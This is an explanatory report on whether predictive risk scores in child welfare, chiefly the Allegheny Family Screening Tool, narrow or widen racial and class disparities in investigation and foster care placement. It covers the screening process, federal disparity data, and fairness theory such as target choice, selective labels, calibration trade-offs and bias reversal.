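# Do predictive risk models in child welfare reduce or reinforce racial and class disparities in foster care placement?

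## How children enter foster care and where risk scores are used

A predictive risk model in child welfare is a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate a child's chance of a later event, such as removal from home within two years. In some US child protection agencies, workers see this estimate, usually as a score, when they decide how to respond to an allegation of abuse or neglect. The main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), used since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

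The child welfare system already had large gaps between groups when agencies began using these models. Compared with white children, Black children enter foster care at about twice the rate and Native American children at about three times the rate. Many of the families involved are poor. Critics argue that a model fitted to the system's past records will carry past racial and class bias into new decisions. Supporters argue that workers without a score already decide inconsistently and with bias, and that a score can narrow the gaps. Much of the disagreement depends on where in the process the score is used and how many decisions other people make between that point and a child's removal.

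### One referral, from hotline to court

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County calls the child abuse hotline because a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. The call is a referral, an allegation to the agency that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. People who meet children through their work made 70.9% of the reports that agencies took up in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). Police and other legal personnel made 21.4% of reports, and school staff made 21.1%.

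A hotline worker, known as the call screener, and a supervisor decide whether to screen the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. They must screen in allegations of abuse and severe neglect, which Pennsylvania law classes as "child protective services" matters and requires the county to begin investigating within 24 hours. These cases made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). The teacher's call would be classed as "general protective services", which covers most neglect. The screener and supervisor have discretion over these referrals and can send someone to see the family (a "field screen") before deciding. The county screened out 52% of such referrals between April 2010 and May 2016.

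If they screen the teacher's call in, an investigator takes over, usually from one of five regional offices. The investigator visits the home, talks to the family and decides whether maltreatment occurred. An official finding of maltreatment is a confirmation (agencies say "substantiated" or "indicated"). In some states a family may instead get an "alternative response", in which the worker looks at what the family needs and makes no finding. The agency then decides whether to open a case, which means it stays involved and offers or requires services, often while the child remains at home. The agency needs a court order to remove a child, although in an emergency police or agency staff can often take the child first, with a hearing to follow within days.

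Most allegations end well before a child enters foster care. In fiscal 2023, agencies received an estimated 4.4 million referrals involving about 7.8 million children, some of whom were named in more than one. About 3.1 million children received an investigation or alternative response, and agencies confirmed 546,159 as victims. The Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard* lists 175,060 children entering foster care that year, but it lacks 2023 data for Washington and Wyoming. Not all of these children came through a maltreatment investigation, since a child's own behavior can also be a reason for placement. The figures have changed little since, with 532,228 confirmed victims in 2024 and 175,008 foster care entries in 2025.

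Data from the hotline stage are the least reliable in this process because states differ in what they count as a referral. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, a policy blog's interpretation of the federal tables, reports referral rates ranging from 19.2 per 1,000 children in Hawaii to 169.1 in Vermont, where the hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency.

### How large the gaps are at each stage

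The federal case files include only children who received a response from an agency. National data therefore cannot separate how much of a gap in investigations comes from people calling more often about one group's children and how much comes from screeners sending more of that group's referrals on for investigation. Only local records can separate the two. Tools like the AFST are meant to change the screening decision.

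*Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States* (2026), a study led by the sociologist Youngmin Yi, estimated that by age 18 a child has a 32.2% chance of being the subject of an investigation, a 9.0% chance of confirmed maltreatment and a 3.6% chance of entering foster care. All three risks had fallen since 2016. Native American and Black children had the highest risks in 2023. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) cites an estimate that more than half of Black children go through an investigation during childhood. The yearly ratio between Black and white children is steadier than those lifetime figures suggest. In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that between 2005 and 2019 Black children were the subject of screened-in reports at a little under twice the white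 rate, and Hispanic children at about the white rate. They excluded Native American children because tribal agencies handle some of those cases and may not appear in the federal files. The Munk School's *Hospitals, Schools, Police* describes research on 2015–2019 data that found disproportionately high reporting of Native American children too, particularly by police and social service staff.

In 2024, the rate of confirmed maltreatment was 13.3 per 1,000 Native American children and 11.8 per 1,000 Black children, compared with 7.2 per 1,000 for all children, according to federal figures reproduced in *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (National Criminal Justice Training Center, 2026). The fuller 2021 breakdown used below comes from the federal statistics page *Child Maltreatment*. The foster care figures include yearly entry rates and a lifetime measure from *Cumulative risks of foster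 care placement for U.S. children* (Doyle, Emanuel and Eyzaguirre, 2026), which followed children born in 2000–2002 through age 18.

| Measure | Native American | Black | Hispanic | White | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed victims per 1,000 children, 2021 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | *Child Maltreatment* |
| Entries to foster care per 1,000, fiscal 2025 | 6.81 | 3.87 | 1.74 | 2.04 | Children's Bureau |
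| In foster care per 1,000, September 30, 2025 | 13.36 | 7.35 | 3.06 | 3.50 | Children's Bureau |
| Ever in foster care by age 18, born 2000–2002 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 3.9% | Doyle and colleagues |

The Black–white ratio is about 1.8 at confirmation and 1.9 at entry to care, roughly the same as when the investigations began. Drake and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing reported children of the same age and sex, with the same type of allegation and reporter, and adjusting for the median income of the child's own racial group in the county. In 2007 Black children had 1.21 times the odds of removal that white children had. By 2017 the figure was 0.78, and the odds ratio for confirmation was 0.82. The unadjusted differences were small in both periods. Most of the national Black–white gap in entries therefore seems to exist before an investigation begins, which is a reason to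 care about screening. Their data don't include Pennsylvania, so they aren't evidence about Allegheny County in particular. The gap widens a little again after entry because Black children stay in care longer.

The pattern is different for Native American children, whose rate is 2.1 times the white rate at confirmation and 3.3 times at entry to foster care. These ratios come from different years and small populations, but they suggest that much of the gap forms after any screening tool is used. The rate for Hispanic children was slightly above the white rate at confirmation in 2021 and slightly below it at entry in 2025.

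The risk of entering foster care also varies widely between states, which national averages don't show. For Black children, the lifetime risk ranged from 4.4% in Virginia to 28.4% in West Virginia. For Native American children in Minnesota, Doyle and colleagues estimated it at 61.5%, though they warn that population counts for small groups are unreliable. They also note that investigators, rather than families, record a child's race. In Michigan, investigators misclassify 8 or 9% of white and Black children, which tends to obscure the disparity in placement decisions.

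Class is harder to measure because the federal foster care figures do not include family income. They do include the circumstances at entry, and a child can have several. Neglect appears in 55% of the 2025 entries, physical abuse in 13%, inadequate housing in 10% and homelessness in 4%. Drake and colleagues use county income, which is a rougher measure. In their comparison of Black and white children for 2017, higher county income was associated with lower odds of removal after a report, but in the Hispanic–white comparison it made no difference. None of these figures provides a ratio for poor families comparable to the racial ones. The causes of the racial gaps are also disputed. The researchers quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Child Abuse and Neglect Rates in the U.S. Are Dropping* point to poverty, while Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026) reply that racism acts at every stage.

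### What a predictive risk model is

Developers build a risk model from old cases. For the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. For each referral, they had about 800 items of information that the county already held when the call came in, as well as a record of what happened to the child afterwards. Allegheny County holds an unusually large amount of data. Its system links child protection records with those of mental health, drug and alcohol, and homeless services, for the child and for parents, siblings and other adults in the home. Families who pay privately for therapy or addiction treatment appear less often in these records, which is one way that class can affect a score even when the model has no field for income.

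The developers must then choose a target variable, the recorded event that the model will predict. Nobody has a complete record of harm to children, so the AFST instead predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a serious event that counties record well, but it is also a decision by the same system whose fairness is in question.

Training means finding the weights that best link the earlier information to the later event. Among the methods the Allegheny team tried was probit regression, which takes the form

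Pr(removal within two years) = Φ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Each x is an item from the records, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each β is its weight. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The team fitted versions with and without race as a predictor and checked them on a validation sample of cases not used in the fitting. Once the weights are fixed, the model can produce a probability for any new referral within moments.

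In Allegheny County, the screener first records the allegation, checks names against the county's data and adds missing household members. The screener then runs the tool, which estimates the chance of removal and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The score is a ranking, so a 20 means a higher estimated chance of removal than a 10, but not a 20% chance or twice the chance.

Most agencies that use a formal risk tool use a kind that is older than predictive risk models. The best known is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of questionnaires. About two thirds of states use some version of it. The worker gathers the facts, enters the answers, and gets a risk level. In a 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services objects that such forms must be short, that some items call for subjective judgment, that workers fill them in incorrectly, and that hardly anyone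 has validated them locally. A predictive risk model uses existing records instead of a form, but those records still include earlier workers' judgments.

The county's review also cites a California comparison by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, and colleagues. Of the 7% of children whom a predictive model rated riskiest, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equal-sized group whom SDM rated riskiest. This is good evidence that the model is better than the SDM questionnaire at predicting what the agency and courts will do. The comparison did not test whether the model treats demographic groups more equally.

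### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) applies only to general protective services referrals, which broadly means neglect, because screeners have a choice only on those. For a referral in the middle range, the screener sees the score and weighs it with the other information. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the score, and the software defaults to screening the referral in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they regularly do.

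The hungry seven-year-old shows how these rules work. If the family has a long history in county records and scores 19, the referral goes to an investigator unless a supervisor steps in. With the same allegation and a score of 6, it closes unless a supervisor steps in. (A younger sibling in the home would rule out the low-risk default.)

After the decision to investigate, no investigator or caseworker sees the score. The county presents this as a safeguard, because the people who confirm the allegation, open a case or go to court do so without knowing the family's score.

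The tool has changed more than once, and results for one version may not hold for another. The first version ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and predicted both removal and a further referral. The county dropped the referral target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Anyone can make a referral, so that target also tied the score closely to which families people report. The second version, introduced in December 2018, predicted only removal and had new data sources and a new display. A third version followed, and the age limits and defaults described above are the county's rules as of 2024.

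When the county introduced the first version of the AFST in August 2016, it also changed its rules on field screens. Until then, it could not screen out a referral involving a child of six or younger without a field screen. It lowered that age to three and added field screens for some families with repeated referrals and for children schooled at home or online. Any comparison of the county before and after August 2016 therefore reflects both the tool and the new rules.

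### Tools at other stages

Several other agencies score referrals at the hotline. In February 2019, Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial of a model built on child welfare and public benefits data to help triage incoming calls, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Larimer County, Colorado, has also run a randomised trial of a call-screening model. Allegheny's review lists Arapahoe County, Colorado, and Los Angeles County among the users of similar systems.

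Los Angeles applies its score later, to help supervisors identify investigations that need closer attention. Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a product of the Florida nonprofit Eckerd, flags children in open cases for extra review. Scores from these open-case tools go to people who are already dealing with the family and may directly influence a removal, so findings do not carry over between these tools and the AFST.

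### From a screening score to a foster care placement

A hotline score can change whether an investigator visits a family. It changes whether a child enters foster care only if the investigator, the agency and a judge, none of whom uses the score, all then make decisions that lead to a different outcome.

The county's own figures give a feel for the size of this. Among children in referrals from March 2010 to April 2014, 13% of those it screened in were in placement at some point in the next two years. So were 5% of those it screened out, presumably after a later referral in most cases. Let s be the share screened in, p the placement rate among them and q the rate among the rest. The placement rate for all referred children is then

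r = s·p + (1 − s)·q

With s at 48%, r is 0.48 × 0.13 + 0.52 × 0.05, or about 9%, which matches the county's average. If a tool closed a ten-percentage-point gap in s between Black and white children, and p and q did not change for either group, the gap in placement would shrink by only 0.8 percentage points.

In practice p and q would change. Screeners already select the more worrying referrals for investigation, so some of the difference between 13% and 5% reflects the families themselves and would remain whatever the screeners did. A tool that changes which families get investigated also changes p. For the highest-scoring referrals, an investigation may matter far more than it does on average. Researchers therefore have to measure a tool's effect on placement directly rather than infer it from a change in screening rates.

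That leaves three questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **Is the score biased?** For instance, does it rate Black children or poor children as riskier than other children who face the same danger?
2. **Are decisions made with the score more or less unequal than decisions made without it?** This depends on how workers use the score and on how they decided before.
3. **Does any change reach foster care placement, or does it stop at investigation?**

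The answers can differ. A score might overstate the risk to Black children and still narrow the racial gap in screening if screeners overstated that risk more without the score. Placements might still not change if the investigations that no longer happen would have ended without a removal.

A disparity is any difference between groups in the rate of a decision, whatever its cause. All the national figures above are disparities in this sense. An unwarranted disparity is a difference in that rate between groups of children who have the same potential for future maltreatment. A tool could reduce one while increasing the other, for example by equalising investigation rates between two groups whose children face different levels of danger.

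## What statistical theory says a risk score can do to disparities

One invented example carries most of the theory. An agency receives referrals about 1,000 children in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 children will come to harm if they stay at home (call them endangered) and the other 900 are safe, so the true risk is 10% in both. The agency treats the groups differently, though. In group A it removes 50% of endangered children and 2% of safe ones. In group B it removes 70% and 5%. Its records then show:

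Group A: 0.50 × 100 + 0.02 × 900 = 50 + 18 = 68 removals, or 6.8%

Group B: 0.70 × 100 + 0.05 × 900 = 70 + 45 = 115 removals, or 11.5%

Suppose a developer fits a model to these records and, unrealistically, it predicts removal perfectly. Its average estimate for group B is 1.7 times its average estimate for group A, although the danger is the same in both groups. More data or a better algorithm would not close this gap, because the model's predictions of removal are already correct.

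When checked against removals, this model has no false positives or false negatives in either group. If an auditor could check it against danger, they would find that it flags 5% of safe children in group B and 2% in group A, and misses 30% of endangered children in group B and 50% in group A. Families in group B therefore face more needless suspicion, while children in group A get less protection. Fairness statistics can't determine which is worse, because that depends on how much an investigation helps a child and how much it harms a family.

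### Targets that record decisions

The problem in the example is the target variable. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) call the difference between what an agency cares about and what its records contain the "construct gap". They studied child maltreatment hotlines and found referrals that workers treated as high risk but that a model predicting foster care placement did not flag. An agency can often make a child safer by providing services, without separating the family. If screeners looked only for cases likely to end in removal, they could overlook children whom those services would protect.

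The target in the invented agency overstates group B's danger, but a bad target can also understate a disadvantaged group's need. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a US health care program that used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Black patients often cost less than equally ill white patients, so ranking by cost can put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

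Developers choose removal as the target partly because they can predict it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe their organisation's audit of a national child welfare model in Latin America. The developers considered five targets and chose entry into a program that separates the child from the family, because the model could predict it best. Many children whose rights are severely violated never enter such a program, because there are no places, a court decides against it, or the agency never hears of them. An agency's habits may well be easier to predict than harm, so predictability is a poor reason to choose a target.

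Allegheny formerly used a model that predicted whether a child would be referred again, which depends on callers' decisions to report. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, write that bias in the original referrals led that model to over-represent Black children. When a model predicts removal instead, its target no longer reflects callers' decisions, but it does reflect those of the agency and the judge.

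De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They train the model on past workers' decisions for types of cases where workers consistently decided the same way, and on the recorded outcome for other cases. This made the model more precise on the cases that the placement target had missed. The method relies on workers having agreed because they were right. If nearly all of them shared a prejudice that made their decisions about some group near-certain, the method would build that prejudice into the model.

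### Missing outcomes and missing records

When a screener closes a referral, nobody learns what an investigator would have found. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. The paper also links it to "verification bias" in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients and so misjudge the accuracy of a cheaper test.

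Let X be the recorded facts about a referral, let D = 1 if the agency screens it in for investigation, and let Y = 1 if the predicted event follows. The agency wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the event given the facts. A model fitted to investigated families estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). The two can differ because screeners also use information missing from the database, such as what the caller said. If screeners always screen out a certain kind of referral, the data contain no outcomes from which to estimate its risk.

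How much this matters depends on the data. In an earlier paper, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova compared real hotline data with partly artificial data. In the partly artificial data, the pattern among screened-in cases did not hold for cases that workers had confidently and correctly closed. In the real data, the placement model gave the confidently closed cases fairly low probabilities, so it largely agreed with the workers.

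Gaps in the predictors can create a disparity even when the target is perfect and nobody's decisions are biased. In another invented case, a county has 1,000 poor families and 1,000 well-off ones. In each group, 200 parents have a drug problem, which raises the risk of harm from 5% to 20%. The true average risk is therefore 8% in both groups. Public clinics treat most of the poor parents, and the county has records of 160 of their 200 drug problems. Most of the well-off parents pay for private treatment, and the county has records of only 40 of their 200.

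A model that predicts actual harm from these records would estimate 20% for any family with a drug record and 6.7% for any family without one. Its estimates would average 8.8% for the poor group and 7.2% for the well-off group. Among families without a record, the true risk is 5.7% for the poor and 7.5% for the well-off, because more of the well-off parents have a problem that the county doesn't know about. The model therefore overstates the risk for poor families without a record and understates it for well-off ones. Jail, probation and behavioral health records can be uneven in the same way. All three were in the Allegheny training data that the American Civil Liberties Union analysed for *The Devil is in the Details*.

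Sparse records can also make a child's risk look lower than it is. In the Latin American system, children with national citizenship received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children there have no national identification number, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider them the group most plausibly at elevated risk.

### Features that stand in for race or poverty

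Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove it from the scores if other features carry the same information. In the earlier example, if 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in one district and everyone else lives in another, a model that uses only the district to predict removal gives group B an average predicted risk of 10.7% and group A 7.6%. About two thirds of the original gap remains.

The Latin American developers deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for other children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the exclusion only made the disparity harder to monitor. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the two researchers conclude that the model in practice detected poverty.

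Such a pattern doesn't prove bias by itself. Poverty may put some children in more danger, and a model that didn't account for this would miss them. A feature is a problem when it predicts the agency's reaction to a family better than it predicts harm, as the district does in the invented example. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the agency, which most agencies lack.

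### Scores that shape later records

The AFST predicts removals that it can also influence, which the ACLU calls a feedback loop. Allegheny's investigators do not see the score, so it cannot directly sway their decisions. But the agency seldom removes a child it has not investigated, so by influencing which families are investigated, the score still affects which removals enter the next set of training data.

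Past contact with an agency can also raise a family's later risk scores if the model uses it as a feature. In the Latin American audit, the model rated children as high risk almost nine times as often if the agency had already dealt with someone in their family. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that some of this may reflect real risk passed down through families, but they point out that one contact, justified or not, then counts against the relatives.

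A loop of this kind can prolong a gap without widening it. Suppose that families with an earlier investigation on file have a 30% chance of another one each year, that all other families have a 10% chance, and that everyone behaves alike. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B start with a record, the agency investigates 12% of group A and 14% of group B in the first year. As more families in both groups acquire a record, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2 by the sixth year. The gap could grow if the developers refitted the model on the new data and a past record came to count for more each time.

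Policing offers a loose analogy. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several systems on simulated data for Baltimore. PredPol was generally the fairest, but its gap between neighborhoods also changed the fastest in most scenarios, which the study attributes to feedback.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Two common tests of a score sound as if they ask for the same thing. A score is calibrated across groups if children with the same score have the same chance of the predicted event whichever group they belong to:

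P(Y = 1 | score = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group B), for every s

A score has equal error rates if it flags the same share of each group's children who will not have the event, and misses the same share of each group's children who will.

The conflict between these tests became famous through COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending by criminal defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white ones. Her argument rests on an identity:

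FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted event.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the event whom the tool flags. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the tool flags.

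Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 children, half of a tool's flags are correct (PPV = 0.5) and the tool flags 60% of the children who will have the event (TPR = 0.6). In the first group, 100 children will have the event (p = 0.1). The tool flags 60 of them and, because half of its flags are wrong, also flags 60 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the second group, 200 children will have the event (p = 0.2). The tool flags 120 of them and 120 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 15%. Children who will not have the event are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group, even though PPV and TPR are the same in both.

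Developers can choose where the inequality falls, but they can't eliminate it. Chouldechova notes that they could accept unequal false negative rates, or let a flag mean different things in different groups, for example by using different cut-offs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result. No scoring method can be calibrated within each group and also give the groups equal average scores, both among people who have the event and among those who don't, unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to risk estimates that people make without a computer, so removing the score doesn't avoid the problem.

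In child welfare, the difference in base rates may result from the choice of target. With removal rates of 6.8% and 11.5%, a PPV of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.6, the false positive rates for groups A and B would be 4.4% and 7.8%. But the two groups are in equal danger, so a model that predicted danger would not face this conflict. Chouldechova raises a similar concern about criminal justice, where police never identify many offenders and the recorded outcome is not reoffending itself. For the same reason, passing a fairness test is weak evidence that a model is fair. A model that predicted removal perfectly would pass every one of these tests against removal, yet it would give group B higher scores even though that group is in no more danger.

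### How a biased score can narrow a gap

A child welfare agency has to make decisions about families with or without a risk score. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that a score can fail a fairness test without making outcomes worse than when people decided alone.

Suppose that without a score, the invented agency's screeners investigate 60% of endangered and 20% of safe children in group A, and 80% and 40% in group B. They therefore investigate 240 children in group A and 440 in group B. The agency then adopts the biased model that predicts removal perfectly. It keeps the total number of investigations at 680, investigates all 183 children whom the model flags, and chooses the other 497 children by lottery.

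| Share investigated | A, no score | B, no score | A, with score | B, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 24.0% | 44.0% | 32.3% | 35.7% |
| Safe children | 20.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 31.0% |
| Endangered children | 60.0% | 80.0% | 63.7% | 78.2% |

The overall gap falls from 20 points to 3.4, and the unwarranted disparities among safe and among endangered children both shrink. This happens because the score, though biased, is less biased than the decisions it replaced. If the screeners had been investigating 340 children from each group, the same score would have created a gap of 3.4 points. Judging a tool therefore requires knowing how biased caseworkers are without it.

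Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, go further and show that biased decisions can produce a model that favors the group they were biased against. Their main example is police searches. An officer searches a pedestrian when the estimated chance of finding contraband is high enough, but accepts a lower chance if the pedestrian is Black:

search if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

In Rambachan and Roth's model, police officers decide whether to search a pedestrian for contraband using both what they record and what they notice but don't record. The more biased officers are against Black pedestrians, the more Black pedestrians they search with little cause for suspicion, and the smaller the share of those searches that find anything. A model fitted to the search results then gives Black pedestrians lower estimates of carrying contraband, and more bias makes those estimates lower still.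 Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they reproduced it in simulations based on more than 350,000 searches in New York City.

The result reverses if the developers choose a different target. A model that predicts whether officers will search someone reproduces the officers' bias, and so does a model that counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. The invented agency shows the same contrast. The table below assumes that investigators always recognise an endangered child when they visit, and that children are removed only after an investigation.

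| What the model predicts | Children in the training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True danger | All | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Danger found by an investigator | Investigated only | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Investigation | All | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| Investigation that finds danger | All | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Removal | All | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Removal | Investigated only | 28.3% | 26.1% |

All six rows describe the same 2,000 children and the same biased agency. In the second row, the model gives group B the lower estimate because the agency's bias against that group led it to investigate many of the group's safe children. In the last row, biased screening lowers the removal rate among group B's investigated children, biased removal raises it, and the two effects almost cancel out.

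The last row is closest to the AFST's second version, because that version's training data, as the ACLU describes it, came from screened-in referrals. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to tell which bias is larger in Allegheny County, but they show that neither "bias in, bias out" nor bias reversal can be assumed for a model of this type.

Rambachan and Roth's baseline result requires that the outcome be recorded without bias, that decision-makers act on information missing from the data, and that their bias work like a lower threshold for one group. Removal does not meet the first condition. Bias from stereotypes, or from noisier judgments about one group, may have different effects. If developers leave race out and the other features don't reveal it, the gap in predictions can widen or narrow.

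### Estimating the risk of closing a referral

A screener needs to know what would happen to a child if the agency did nothing. An ordinary model doesn't estimate that, because the outcomes it is trained on include the effects of past investigations and services. If services helped one kind of family, those families look safe in the data, so a similar family may later get a low score and no help. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) propose predicting the outcome under one specified decision instead.

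Y⁰ is the outcome if the agency screens a referral out, and T = 1 if it screened the referral in. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X]. The counterfactual model is meant to estimate E[Y⁰ | X], but its developers fit it only to referrals that the agency screened out, which estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. This works if investigating one family does not affect another's outcome, if every kind of referral has some chance of being screened out, and if X contains everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. Nobody can test that last assumption from the data. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable because their records include allegation types and the workers' own risk ratings. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose paper shares a coauthor with theirs, stress that what callers say is crucial to screeners and missing from the algorithm's data.

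Checking the model requires a correction too. Coston and colleagues estimate the average outcome without investigation as

(1/n) Σ [ (1 − T)/(1 − π̂(X)) × (Y − ŝ₀(X)) + ŝ₀(X) ]

where ŝ₀(X) is the model's estimate and π̂(X) is the estimated chance that the agency screens the referral in. Each referral contributes its estimate. Screened-out referrals also contribute the model's error on them, and that error counts for more if the agency usually investigates referrals of that kind. The method is called doubly robust because it can tolerate a misspecified model of either the decision or the outcome, provided that the other one is right.

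A test on more than 30,000 Allegheny hotline calls compared the ordinary and counterfactual models, using a new referral within six months as the outcome. The ordinary model looked better when judged against recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model did better on the corrected check. If the county screened in half of all calls, the ordinary model would have screened in just over half of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 73% for the counterfactual model.

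The counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated between Black and white families when checked against recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both groups under the corrected check. Coston and colleagues attribute the apparent miscalibration to the agency investigating Black families' cases more often, which lowered those families' later risk.

A standard fairness correction can make false negatives more common and less equal between groups. Using artificial data, Coston and colleagues started with a model whose false negative rate averaged 50% in both groups, then applied a method that equalises error rates in the recorded outcomes. The true false negative rate rose to 58% in the group that had received more help and 64% in the group that had received less. They did not run this test on the Allegheny data, which were already balanced by race on these measures, so the result shows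 a possible harm, not one that happened in the county.

The counterfactual model also leaves the target problem where it was. Its outcome is a new referral, which depends on who calls the hotline.

Developers can easily miss the distinction, including when they have a language model write the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write prediction code for artificial records based on Allegheny's. Without a hint, 23% of the newer models' usable answers accounted for the effect of past decisions, and none of the older models' did. When the prompt plainly described how screening affects outcomes, the newer models' rate rose to nearly 100%. Without the hint, 57% of the newer models' answers mentioned the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code.

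### When a worker reads the score

These results show that a score can be biased even when it predicts its target perfectly, and that the fairness criteria conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They can't show whether a tool widens or narrows disparities in use, or by how much, so researchers have to measure its effect.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that a score's effect on disparities can depend on what the worker using it already believes. A screener might wrongly believe that children in group B are in more danger than children in group A. In the paper's simplest model, a score that ignores group membership moves the screener's estimates for both groups by the same amount, so the mistaken gap remains. A score calculated separately for each group gives the screener evidence against that belief.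 Leaving race out of a risk model can therefore produce more unequal decisions than including it.

Preliminary lab results from Gillis and colleagues fit this. Participants saw the average result of similar test-takers and estimated how well people had done on a math test. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed on the whole that women had done worse, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the difference in their guesses was indistinguishable from zero. Gillis and colleagues think most participants had misjudged how education relates to math performance differently for men and women, rather than simply marking women down. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, raises the similar possibility that a risk score could change the stereotypes workers use when they have no outside benchmark.

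The correction works in the lab because the averages are true. But the invented agency's removal rates are a misleading measure of danger, so a score calculated separately for each group would give even an unbiased screener a reason to think that children in group B face 1.7 times the danger.

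## How consistent and how biased unaided caseworkers are

Caseworkers who decide without a risk score can be inconsistent, so a child's outcome depends on who gets the case. They can also be biased, treating one group of children worse than another with the same needs. Suppose an office splits similar cases equally between two investigators. The first removes 2% of white children and 2% of Black children, while the second removes 4% of white children and 8% of Black children. Overall, the office removes 3% of white children and 5% of Black children, a gap of two percentage points.

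If a new rule makes both investigators act like the office average, the inconsistency disappears but the gap is still two points. If it makes both act like the second investigator, the gap doubles. An office can also be very inconsistent but have no average gap, for example if one investigator is harsher on Black families and another is harsher on white families by the same amount. A tool that makes workers more consistent therefore doesn't necessarily make them fairer.

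### How much workers differ on similar cases

The most direct test of consistency is to give several workers the same case file and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when the usual answer is "no". If two workers each mark 10% of files as unsafe at random, they will agree on 82% of files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

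Here pₒ is the share of files on which the workers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two workers agreed on 85% of files, κ would be only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

In *Examination of the Racial Disparities Present in Child Welfare Assessment of Safety*, Klinman and Graham (2022) doubt that different workers, or the same worker on two occasions, would fill in Washington State's safety form the same way. Citing a 2019 reliability study by Vial and colleagues, they expect less agreement on items that aren't tied to observable behavior, such as whether caregivers "cannot control their behavior". They give no agreement rates for Washington, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

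A case file also leaves out the home visit. Researchers can test consistency on real cases in Michigan, where each local office assigns most new cases to the next investigator in line. They exclude sexual abuse allegations and recent repeat reports, which aren't assigned by rotation. Over hundreds of cases, investigators in the same area should see similar families, so large differences in their removal rates come from the investigators.

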